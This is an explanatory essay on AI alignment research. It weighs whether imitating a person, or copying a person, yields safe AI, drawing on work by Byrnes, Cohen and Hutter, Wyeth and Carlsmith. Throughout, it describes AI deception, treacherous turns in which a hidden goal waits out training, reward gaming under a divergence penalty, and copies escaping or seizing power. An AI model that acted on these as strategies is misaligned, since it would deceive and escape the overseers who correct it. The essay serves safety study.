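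An AI might imitate skilled people, or it might have goals about the future and search for actions that achieve them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. Unless programmers find some way to prevent it, a consequentialist AI will use any means that work, so a rule that lying is bad becomes a rule that "it's bad to get caught lying".

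Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. If language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually build superintelligence another way. If developers do get language models that far, they will have had to add the full power of consequentialism. He considers the first outcome more likely, but expects both to lead to ruthless agents unless someone makes a technical breakthrough.

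To support the dilemma, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in such a box would invent new sciences, as humanity has done since the Stone Age. For the models to do the same, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to choose ideas by whether they worked. Over the centuries, the results of that selection would far outweigh what the models had learned from people.

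Byrnes's critics find their best counterexample in humans. People pursue goals and invent things, yet most are not ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might do the same. Byrnes agrees that most people are not ruthless, but attributes their restraint to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's rewards. He doubts that a language model's imitation of kindness could guide its learning in the same way.

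One critic thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep such systems nice, though he was less sure about superintelligence. Developers could repeat *character training*, which reinforces traits such as honesty, as the systems learn. People's existing values also affect what they learn from experience. For example, someone who achieves a narrow goal often notices if doing so has damaged something else she cares about, and changes course.

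Byrnes replied that character training works because human writing connects the words "I will be honest" with honest behaviour. If everyone who wrote those words then lied, the same training would produce a liar. As a model moves away from human text, the connection may weaken. Developers could use an unchanging copy of the original model to judge the new one, but Byrnes expects that strong training would produce behaviour that the judge wrongly approves, and that weak training would eventually fail to keep the new model close to the original.

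His account of how narrow rewards distort behaviour is convincing, and the Pac-Man example doesn't depend on speculation about superintelligence. The dilemma is less convincing because it assumes that selecting ideas by their results will eventually overwhelm every other influence. That doesn't happen in people, and nobody has shown that only a brain's wiring can prevent it. A critic also objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language-model training, so the claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation may not stay true for long.

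For a copy of Maria, the source of the reward matters most. Maria learned about refrigerators partly through her own discomfort at having failed a clinic. A copy rewarded for the number of working refrigerators might become a better judge of machines but lose the concern for clinics that made Maria study refrigerators.

### Drift in a perfect copy

Even an exact copy of Maria that learned just as she does would learn from different experiences than hers. She might spend her leave looking after her father while the copy reads applications, and after a year either might think the other had the wrong priorities.

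Running the copy faster would widen the gap. As a rough model, suppose experience changes the person and the copy in small, unrelated steps. The typical gap then grows with the square root of the total years the two have lived since the copying. If both run at the same speed for a year, they have lived two years in total, and the gap is about 1.4 times the change one person undergoes in a year. If the copy runs ten times faster, the total is 11 years and the gap is about 3.3 times that change. At a hundred times faster, the gap is about 10 times that change. The model leaves out shared experiences, which would keep the two closer, and any steady pressure in one direction, which would separate them faster.

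A copy running at a hundred times Maria's speed would experience an hour's conversation with her as more than four days. In a discussion of worlds populated by human emulations, one commenter expected that a fast copy would find conversations boring and would soon have different values. Another replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed and feel some affection for their younger selves. A copy might likewise remain fond of Maria, but its values could still diverge from hers.

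Byrnes asked Wyeth why anyone with a good imitation of a person shouldn't run a million copies at high speed. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would be, since no human has lived that long. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* doubted that a person's values always settle into a unique final state, and guessed that the outcome depends on the person's environment. If so, Maria and her copy could both reflect carefully and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

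Wyeth acknowledges in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that a copy made once would tend to drift unless someone took measures to prevent it. The copy would have to keep studying the original person just to understand her goals perfectly, and he suspects that under most conditions its alignment with her would eventually break down anyway. The copy could learn from new recordings that Maria now puts care for the elderly ahead of clinics. But it would act on this only if it still aimed to serve her goals rather than its own, and that aim could drift too.

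## The claim that accurate imitation is enough for safety

Drift would be less alarming if it could only turn Maria's copy into a somewhat different person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, and a good imitator shouldn't make such an obvious mistake.

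The claim covers extinction but not theft or bad grants. It also doesn't extend to agents trained to pursue long-term goals as competently as possible, which Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous. One critic objected that nobody has ever had the chance to dominate everyone else, so we have no record of what people would do with that chance. This is a fair point about an imitator that somehow became all-powerful, but one with roughly Maria's abilities would be as unable to seize the world as she is.

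### Six routes to disaster

Cohen and Hutter then try to rebut six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. The oldest comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He was responding to proposals for a superintelligence that only answers questions and supposedly has no goals, and he argued that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Very few of the computations a computer could run lead to good answers, so something has to steer it towards useful information and efficient methods.

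To predict Maria's verdict on a long application, an imitator may have to decide whether to examine the budget or the letters first. Suppose a process inside the imitator directs its attention, with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so according to this argument, a clever enough process would take control of humanity and use everything available to predict Maria better.

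Cohen and Hutter answer that the process would have no reason to think its choices could affect the Earth. Those choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. A model of that computation explains all their effects, and it is much simpler than a model in which the choices also affect the Earth. The process may know a lot about the Earth, including the computer it runs on, because it predicts people who live there. But to compare its options, it has to know what would happen if it chose differently, and a description of what does happen doesn't include that. The process would need an extra rule linking each possible choice to the state of one particular computer.

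This argument is convincing for a single prediction, where nothing that happens after the answer matters. It's less secure for an imitator that spends years writing letters and reading the replies, since what it writes visibly changes what it reads next. The argument then depends on the process optimizing only the accuracy of the current prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes "an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy" in its list of what a trained language model might turn out to be.

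Three of the other arguments fail, according to Cohen and Hutter, because the behaviour being imitated is human:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. If a routine inside the imitator computes which emails Maria would send to raise money, nobody has yet sent any emails.
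- David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. But no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world to make sure of it, so the simpler rule doesn't fit the data.
- A 2022 story by Gwern features a text imitator that comes to believe it is a superintelligent AI in a story and acts accordingly. Human authors can describe such an AI's victory, but they can't write a plan that would work, so neither could a system that imitates them. Cohen and Hutter note that Gwern thought the scenario plausible enough to discuss, not likely.

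Christiano argued in 2016 that a very open-minded predictor would have to consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings somewhere else are producing its data. These beings would match human behaviour exactly until one well-timed false prediction could give them influence over our world. He considered this argument only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter think the hypothesis is needlessly complicated, because if the beings choose which world to copy from some range of important worlds, the predictor could use that range directly without the beings. The dispute depends on how much weight a predictor should give to such hypotheses, which nobody knows how to calculate.

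### A limit on total error

These weights matter most for a *Bayesian imitator*, an idealised learner that keeps a list of hypotheses about how Maria behaves. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every decision, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to Maria's choice, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In the purest version, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate behaviour, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight.

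Suppose one hypothesis, μ, describes Maria exactly and has prior weight w. The imitator's average, ξ, includes w times μ, so for any sequence of decisions x

ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), and therefore ln[μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side of the second inequality, averaged over everything Maria might do, is the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between her and the imitator over all her decisions. This total cannot exceed ln(1/w), however long she works. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is about 693 nats.

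That weight corresponds to a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too short to describe a person from scratch. A one-megabyte program would raise the limit to about 5.5 million nats. The 1,000-bit figure makes more sense for a predictor that has already learned about people in general and only has to learn what is particular to Maria.

The limit applies to the total error and doesn't determine when the errors happen. If the imitator gave a 10 per cent chance to something Maria would never do, each such decision would add about 0.105 nats to the total. At 400 applications a year, it could make this error on every application for more than 16 years before reaching the limit of 693 nats. It could instead be almost perfect for decades and then fail badly.

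For example, suppose a rival hypothesis matches the true hypothesis about Maria except that it predicts a forged signature the first time a grant exceeds $1 million. If the rival has 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis, it will keep that advantage through every smaller grant, because the two agree on those. When the first large grant arrives, the imitator gives forgery a probability of 99.9 per cent. If Maria is still making the decisions, she signs honestly, and the imitator loses 6.9 nats and eliminates the rival. The limit allows about 100 mistakes of this size, but if the imitator is making the decisions, the first such mistake is an actual forgery.

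### Asking Maria when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) changes the imitator so that it asks for help at such moments. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and considers only those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. It then gives each possible act the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses it considers assigns to that act. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks Maria to decide.

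Suppose one hypothesis gives a 90 per cent chance that Maria will approve an application, and another gives 70 per cent. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves the application 70 per cent of the time, rejects it 10 per cent of the time, and asks her the other 20 per cent. When the large grant arrives, the rival hypothesis gives forgery a 100 per cent chance, while the true hypothesis gives it none. The lower probability is then zero for every action, so the imitator always asks. This holds even if the rival has 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis, as long as α is small enough that the imitator still considers the true one.

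The paper proves that the true hypothesis always stays among those taken seriously with probability at least 1 − α/w, or 99 per cent if α is a hundredth of w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than Maria to choose a given act. Even counting the decisions it passes to her, an act is at most twice as likely as it would be if she decided alone, and an act she would never choose doesn't happen.

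Small increases can still build up over many decisions. Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any event over a fixed period, and show that this bound shrinks towards zero as the event becomes less likely with Maria making the decisions. Ross and Bagnell assumed that a bad step could do only limited damage and that the task would start afresh after each attempt. The newer result needs neither assumption, so it suits a charity that a single forgery could close permanently.

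None of this would be useful if the imitator asked about everything. The paper proves that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite expected total, so it must ask less and less often. In a small simulation, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the agent it was copying. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

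The guarantee is much weaker for anything as complicated as a person. If there are two possible acts, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and α is a hundredth of w, the limit on the total of the cubes is about 10¹²¹². Maria could answer questions all day for the rest of her life and the total would not come near that limit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that watching her for a while first could raise w considerably. They also have to assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, and accept that a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real person.

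### A neural network is a single hypothesis

Nobody can run the Bayesian imitator, because it has far too many hypotheses. Training a neural network produces one set of weights, which is more like choosing a single hypothesis than keeping a ranked list. A network has no rival hypotheses to compare before it acts, so it has no built-in way to detect that the large grant is a dangerous case. One commenter on Cohen's work thought there was a significant chance that running enough hypotheses to be safe would multiply the computation for each prediction by 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

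Engineers could train ten networks on Maria's records and send her any case where the networks' outputs differ. This would catch some mistakes, but networks trained on the same data in the same way may share a fault. If all ten relied on the rural clinic's letterhead, their outputs would match and the case would not go to Maria.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, tries to keep more of the Bayesian argument. It proposes a predictor with no goals, trained to approximate the probabilities a Bayesian would reach, and puts any goal-directed behaviour in separate code that people can inspect. The safety case still depends on how accurate the approximation is.

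### A goal that waits

The large grant also illustrates a more sinister possibility, in which a process inside the imitator has its own goal and imitates Maria only until it has an opportunity to pursue that goal. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses the term "treacherous turn" for any case where a system appears to perform well in training, then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment. Cohen presented the querying imitator partly as an answer to this problem. In a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he said that the querying imitator limits what such a process could accomplish, but he didn't claim that eliminating the process in practice would be easy.

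The argument for ordinary networks comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and is the last of the six that Cohen and Hutter contest. In the argument, the hidden process understands that it is in training and that training will alter it if it answers wrongly. To protect its goal, it imitates Maria perfectly until it can act freely, so its test scores would be as good as those of a faithful copy.

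Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and that it claims only that such deception could happen. They also doubt that the process would form the beliefs that such deception requires. As with the process that directs attention, nothing in its training requires it to think about a world that continues after the current computation.

Their other reply is about how training changes a network. To imitate Maria, the network must contain a part that predicts what she would do. During training, the hidden process only lets that part's answer through, so training should replace the process with a fixed connection and use the freed capacity to improve the predictions. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design, and it becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

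Another reason to doubt the claim is that training corrects only what affects the score. A process that stays inactive until a grant exceeds $1 million might therefore survive training on smaller grants. It would disappear only if the network needed the capacity for something else or if the engineers thought to include large grants in the training data.

In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic about prediction because it is so simple that they consider it the easiest kind of goal they know of to instil reliably. But they warn that knowing only that a system was trained to predict does not rule out any behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Even a system that really does just predict can be dangerous if it predicts the wrong thing. For example, if Maria starts letting an AI assistant draft her letters, a system that accurately imitates those letters will partly be imitating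 the assistant.

### Using an imitator as a leash

Developers who add reinforcement learning usually rely on the divergence penalty to keep the model close to the imitator it started as. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty protects less than one might hope when that imitator is Bayesian, even if it learned from a perfectly trustworthy person.

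A Bayesian imitator can't rule out much in a new situation. Any hypothesis about Maria has a variant that matches it until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. The added instruction might take only 100 bits. Maria's record contains no evidence against this variant, so the imitator has to give such hypotheses at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight. An agent could therefore switch to that behaviour with a one-off penalty of about 69 nats and continue it with no further penalty.

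A pure imitator would almost never take an action with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but reinforcement learning can make that action routine if it earns a high reward. More records of Maria would hardly help. They would leave fewer simple events that had never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

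One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded whenever the student, played by the original Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. The agent had a fixed budget of divergence from the original for each conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time, but it spent most of its budget switching to silence early in the conversation.

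With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can routinely do something that the original model would do in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When another language model compared conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time.

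The final analysis included only six agents, and Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour tends to be simple. It did show that an agent can use a modest budget to adopt one odd behaviour and then keep it.

The proposed remedy is to penalize the agent for departing from the querying imitator. As long as the true hypothesis is among those the imitator gives significant weight, the imitator never assigns an act a higher probability than Maria would. Staying close to the imitator is then at least as strict a requirement as staying close to Maria, and the agent cannot commit forgery if she never would. But the agent may often have no permitted act and need to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build a practical version, and they are reluctant to recommend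 a group of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Whether imitators can compete

Even a perfectly safe imitator would be of limited use if other developers built something much more capable. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that safe training should cost no more and work no worse than other training, because otherwise people will have a reason to build unsafe systems. Imitation does badly by this standard because it requires a person who already knows roughly how to do the task well, and copying that person doesn't usually lead to performance far beyond human ability.

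Leike and colleagues prefer to learn a reward from human feedback, because people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Maria might likewise recognise an excellent vaccination scheme that she would never have thought of. But learning a reward brings back reinforcement learning and the dangers of a flawed reward.

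Defenders of imitation reply that a copy can be useful without being cleverer than its original. Wyeth argues that a faithful copy of a safety researcher could run faster as computers improved, which would in effect make it a superhuman researcher that people had reason to trust. Many copies could work in parallel to look for a safe way to build something more capable. Imitation would then need to stay competitive only until they found one.

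Speed helps less with research that has to wait for real-world results. If a project needs 20 years of thought and five years of experiments, a copy running at 100 times human speed would finish the thinking in about ten weeks, but the project would still take more than five years. The copies would also have to develop new ideas, and Byrnes doubts that a pure imitator can. Wyeth himself expects that running many short simulations of a person would be much less capable for its cost than other methods.

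Asking for help would slow the copies further. A thousand copies of Maria, each working at 100 times her speed, would make 40 million decisions a year. If they asked her about only one in 1,000, she would face 40,000 questions a year, which is 100 times the number of decisions she makes now. The copies could let the questions pile up, or act without her and lose the guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments restrict the spread of competent long-term planning agents and regulate imitators more lightly. This would reduce the pressure to abandon imitation, but regulators would have to decide how to treat systems that begin as imitators and then go through reinforcement learning, as most leading language models do.

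## Whether a faithful copy of a person would be safe

Suppose the engineers succeed, and the system has the same mind as Maria, including everything she cares about, but runs faster. The trustees still have to decide how much power to give it.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth argues that a faithful copy of a person shows how a more capable agent could have almost the same aims as a less capable one. His evidence is mostly how he expects he would act. He wouldn't force his copy to work for him, and he doesn't think he would plot against his original if he were the copy. Both would want to protect his family and prevent human extinction. As the copy, he would also feel attached to his original, partly because before the scan he wouldn't have known which of the two he would become.

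This is one person's guess about a situation nobody has been in. Wyeth allows that a copy forced to work constantly without reward might escape and take over its original's life, which it would regard as its own. But he only needs to show that close agreement is possible, and one sufficiently sentimental person would be enough.

### Upload sufficiency and necessity

Wyeth then proposes that copying is essentially the only way to get such close agreement. He divides his view into four claims.

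| Claim | Meaning | Wyeth's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical copy cares at least a little about its original | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | A copy can share its original's aims almost perfectly, even if those aims concern only the original's welfare | Roughly true of some people, but not of everyone |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to make a smarter agent that serves a typical person without basing it on a copy of that person | Has never seen a convincing alternative |
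| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can make a perfectly aligned successor that is not a copy | Reasonably plausible, and may hold for nearly everyone |

Weak sufficiency would matter a great deal if the copy became the most powerful agent in the world. A copy that cared even a little about Maria would protect her and not let anyone take her apart for raw materials. However, the claim covers only Maria, so everyone else's safety would depend on how much she cares about them.

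Strong sufficiency has an exception, since torture could probably make almost any copy act against its original. Wyeth thinks such cases could be rare, but he also expects drift to weaken a copy's loyalty over time.

Wyeth uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to illustrate why a copy might be necessary. To predict Maria's preferences across a huge range of tasks, the machine in that game may need a model of her so detailed that it amounts to a copy, though it doesn't need to include details like how she bends her wrist when she flosses. Wyeth predicts that if any such scheme succeeds, it will very likely be because the machine has such a model.

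A commenter objected that any powerful program with goals would learn to model the people it deals with, whether or not it was aligned with them. Wyeth replied that an agent can have a model of someone without making that model central to its decisions. The distinction is fair, but he still has to show that an aligned agent must make the model central. He knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against his view, and would like to see a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves.

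### Altruists, parents and friends

People often look after each other without being copies, which seems to count against the claim that a copy is necessary. Wyeth finds altruists the hardest case. Most altruists care less about other people than those people care about themselves, but completely selfless altruists might share the same aims. Wyeth accepts this as a possible counterexample, though he suspects that even they would each build a slightly different ideal world. If Maria mainly wants fewer people to die of treatable illness, a colleague who wants the same thing might serve her aims as well as a copy would.

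Wyeth argues that parents are not truly aligned with their children. Parents partly create the agreement between them by passing on their own values, and children seem to want their parents' approval from the start. He thinks friendship also supports his view, because how close two friends are seems to him to be essentially how well each can simulate the other.

That is doubtful, since a con man may also simulate his victim in great detail. The reply about parents works only if the standard is near-perfect alignment. A parent who cares deeply about a child but disagrees with the child about many things is still a good example of a stronger agent that is safe for a weaker one. By Wyeth's own account, many copies wouldn't be near-perfectly aligned either.

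He also considers confining a superintelligence to a box and having it produce mathematical proofs for software to check. This might be useful without copying anyone, but the system could attack the checker or withhold proofs to mislead its users, so he doubts this exception matters much in practice.

### Values that refer to oneself

Some values are *indexical*, meaning they depend on who holds them, where and when. Wyeth, for example, wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years and wouldn't be satisfied if something else solved them all. He expects such values to be common because a limited mind can't represent the whole world, so it has to reason about itself and its own mistakes. Its concepts then refer to itself, and so do the values that depend on them. A copy that goes on doing mathematics would satisfy more of what Wyeth wants than an unrelated AI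 could.

A copy can also come into conflict with its original because they have the same values. Suppose Maria's strongest wish is "I want to run this charity". Her copy inherits the wish exactly, but "I" now refers to the copy. When Maria returns from leave, each wants to be the one running the charity, though their values are in one sense identical. If Maria had wanted only that the charity be run well, they could have agreed on who should run it.

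Wyeth recognises this problem: someone has to "re-center" the original's values when making the copy, and he says this can fail when the values are highly indexical. A commenter also pointed out that some people want power for themselves, not for a model of them. Strong sufficiency would be least likely to hold for such people, because an accurate copy would be selfish too.

### Copies of dangerous people

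*3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, points out that copies would not be aligned with people in general, or even with each other, because people aren't aligned with one another. A commenter on Wyeth's post gave examples including a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and religious ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to build communities where nobody could disagree. The commenter thought that somebody, given enough power, would build Hell and start sending people there. An AI perfectly aligned with such a person could be worse than one that caused extinction.

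Wyeth answered that this risk is much smaller than the risk from unaligned AI. Once the technology is well tested, he wants to copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some copies turned out evil, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

His reply depends on whether the other copies could stop a bad one. Suppose one person in 50 would abuse great power. Copying one person then carries a 2 per cent risk of choosing badly. With 11 people, the chance of including at least one such person rises to about 20 per cent, but the chance that such people form a majority is about one in 37 million. Copying more people is therefore safer if the majority can stop one bad copy, but more dangerous if one copy can do irreparable damage before the others react. A copy that duplicated itself every day would also outnumber the ten others after four days,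 unless they did the same or somebody controlled the computers.

The calculation assumes that each person's character is independent of the others' and stays the same after copying. If power corrupts most people, all 11 copies may go wrong together. Byrnes considers this possibility in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, partly through an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks decency depends on at least a slim chance of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody could detect, so the thought of being found out would no longer restrain it.

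The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, and may care how they would look even to a cartoon character who could never catch them. The optimist also says that Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore had great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, but admits that he never had absolute power. We can learn from one such leader that power does not always corrupt, but not much about what Maria would become if nobody could stop her.

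### Power over copies

Another commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* worried more about what people would do to copies. Someone could run a private server full of them and mistreat them without anyone knowing. The commenter argued that democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up against the government, and that governments would gradually stop defending the rights of copies because copies on private servers couldn't revolt.

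Wyeth thought nobody could predict a world of copies in such detail. He aimed to be one of the early copies and help shape that world's laws, culture and technology. The commenter answered that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, that copying would allow larger differences than ever before, and that people needed a plan now. Wyeth agreed that they needed a plan, but expected many people to work on one if copying began to look practical.

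His reply is hard to accept because the people with the most reason to want protection would already be running on someone else's computer. Abuse would also undermine his safety argument. He concedes that a copy might turn against an original who exploited it, and it would have at least as much reason to turn against a stranger who did the same. The trustees would therefore also have to decide how they would treat Maria's copy to judge whether it was safe.

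### Competition from less human designs

Even well-treated and well-chosen copies might be outcompeted by less human minds. The commenter who worried about dangerous people imagined two companies. One uses only copies of humans, while the other designs minds that can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, split into several personalities and merge again, and write complex software at the first attempt. If these changes make minds more capable, competition will favour the second company.

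Wyeth lists several ways the first company could still win. Governments could ban reckless changes to minds, copies could learn to improve themselves with little loss of alignment, or a small group of early copies could take some decisive action. He concludes that this is "something our emulations can figure out". That may be true, but the copies might already be losing when they start working on the problem.

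Wyeth's own discussion of computing power makes the problem look harder. If copies needed ten times as much computing power as other AI to do the same work, their owners would have to control about 91 per cent of the world's computing power to keep up. Wyeth thinks a constant disadvantage might be tolerable, because people would trust their own copies more and so run more of them. But he expects the disadvantage to grow, since human brains are not built for rapid self-improvement. If copies came to need 100 times as much, their owners would have to control 99 per cent.

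Copies could improve themselves to compete. Wyeth thinks a copy could safely write software tools whose workings it understands, but he doubts that such tools would be enough. The copy would also have to become more rational, and he has not yet worked out how in his research. The more the copy changed itself, the less its resemblance to Maria would guarantee that it was safe.

### A contested view of values

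Wyeth's claims about necessity also rest on a view about what values are. A commenter contrasted two possibilities. There may be facts about the right way to turn a person's muddled emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences, in which case an AI could apply those facts to Maria without running a copy of her. Or there may be no such facts, and Maria can only think until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her psychology. In that case, the only way to find out what she would decide might be to run her mind.

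Wyeth thinks the second view is basically right. A person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, in which case evaluating them exactly would require running the mind. The commenter asked whether a safety plan should depend on a philosophical assumption that experts dispute and probably can't settle in time. If the first view is right, copying Maria might even be the wrong approach, because her copy could lack the ability or patience to work out what she ought to want.

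Wyeth replied that his plan doesn't depend on the assumption, because its purpose is to prevent extinction. If some copies can work out their values, or build an AI that can, they will have plenty of time to do so after the immediate danger has passed. This is a good defence of copying as a temporary measure, but not of strong necessity. If the first view is correct, there may be another way to make an aligned successor, even if copying is useful for gaining time.

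The commenter also feared what a mistaken copy might do with the resources of whole galaxies. Wyeth shared the fear of extreme suffering and hoped that good government could prevent it, though he noted that present societies have both animal cruelty laws and factory farms. He was less concerned about a future that fell 10 or 20 per cent short of its potential.

### Whom to copy first

Wyeth suggested choosing the first few batches of people for their philosophical competence, so that they would be less likely to make a mistake permanent. The commenter replied that such people would be unusual in other ways. For example, philosophers are more likely than most people to be atheists, so many religious people might oppose the choice.

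The commenter had assumed that Wyeth meant to copy everyone at about the same time, and asked why the first copies would otherwise share their power by copying anyone else. Wyeth said he couldn't guarantee that he would be included, but would fight for it. He said that if he were in the first group, he would not try to rule alone and would probably choose many rationalists, members of a community interested in reasoning and AI risk, for the second.

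This answer shows how much the first choice matters, because each group may prefer people like themselves. Another commenter proposed avoiding the choice by training one network to imitate all of humanity. Wyeth objected that a simulation of everyone has no values of its own. Somebody would have to choose a voting system and rules for how the simulated people interact, and the outcome could depend on those choices. He would rather give each person an AI and let them work things out.

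Maria might be a good candidate because she has spent fifteen years giving away other people's money honestly. But trustees, auditors and colleagues were watching her, so her record doesn't show how she would behave if no one were watching. The criteria may also conflict, since the best philosopher may not be the person most willing to share power. And the person most eager to be copied first may want it for bad reasons.

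### Carlsmith's case against human likeness as the standard

So far, the question has been whether a copy could handle enormous power. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that safety researchers should not be trying to build an AI that can handle that much power. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current training methods to give AI systems a complicated mix of alien motives. They think a superintelligence with such motives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless.

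Carlsmith traces this argument to an older assumption that an AI's values must be exactly right because extreme optimisation makes small errors disastrous. He accepts this for an AI that pursues long-term goals without limit. But the same reasoning applies to human-like motives with minor flaws. Even an AI with perfect values might take over, though it would then use its power well. In an earlier essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he calls being fit for almost unlimited power "the wrong standard".

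He would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. It should refuse because of what the action is, rather than because of its consequences. For example, an honest person may refuse to lie today even if refusing means she will tell five lies later.

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, even if no human has that motive. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would count if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. His question is therefore broader than whether an AI resembles Maria, but if an AI can be safe without even sharing our concepts, it can be safe without being a copy of her.

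### The image-classifier analogy

Carlsmith explains why alien motives might be safe enough by comparing them to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software processes images differently from people, and altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool it. It may still label most new photographs correctly, including many unlike those it learned from. Choosing an action that follows instructions could be a similar task of sorting options into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

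If the software were instead asked for the most catlike image possible, a slight error in its idea of a cat could have a large effect, because the search would favour images that the error caused it to overrate. Carlsmith thinks refusing rogue actions is more like sorting photographs, whereas giving an AI unlimited power to improve the world is more like searching for the most catlike image.

He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference need not be catastrophic if those cases never arise, or if the AI merely behaves oddly in them. Human ideas of honesty differ too, and we can trust two friends who would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lie. By this standard, an alien imitator that always refused to forge signatures in the situations it met would be safer with Maria's chequebook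 than a perfect copy of a thief.

The analogy shows that a system can generalise well without thinking as people do, but it is less reassuring about an AI that searches thousands of plans for the one that best achieves a goal. The search could find a rare harmful plan that the AI's rules fail to exclude, much as someone trying to fool the cat software will eventually find a picture that works. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, and says alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. The analogy is also weaker because image software doesn't try to deceive its testers and its mistakes can't end the world.

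He therefore hopes mainly to use AI of intermediate ability, with few opportunities to go rogue, to help find something better. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds smarter than people. But he says his opponents still need to give an argument that a slight change in a safe AI's decision rules would probably lead it to seize power.

### What defenders of human likeness can answer

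Defenders of human likeness can accept Carlsmith's standard and argue that a copy is the best way to meet it. People have long practice predicting one another, and Carlsmith agrees that knowing a system works as people do would give us more confidence in it. People have also designed many safeguards against human weaknesses. If Maria needs a second signature for a large grant, her copy can be required to get one too, though the second signer would have to keep up with the copy's speed.

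They can also argue that reliable restraint comes from human motives. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people keep to their principles largely because they want to think well of themselves. An AI trained to get results might lack that motive and treat the same principles as obstacles to work around. Byrnes attributes human restraint to social instincts, including one he calls "Approval Reward", the brain's reward for thinking that people we admire approve of us. He suggests giving AI something similar.

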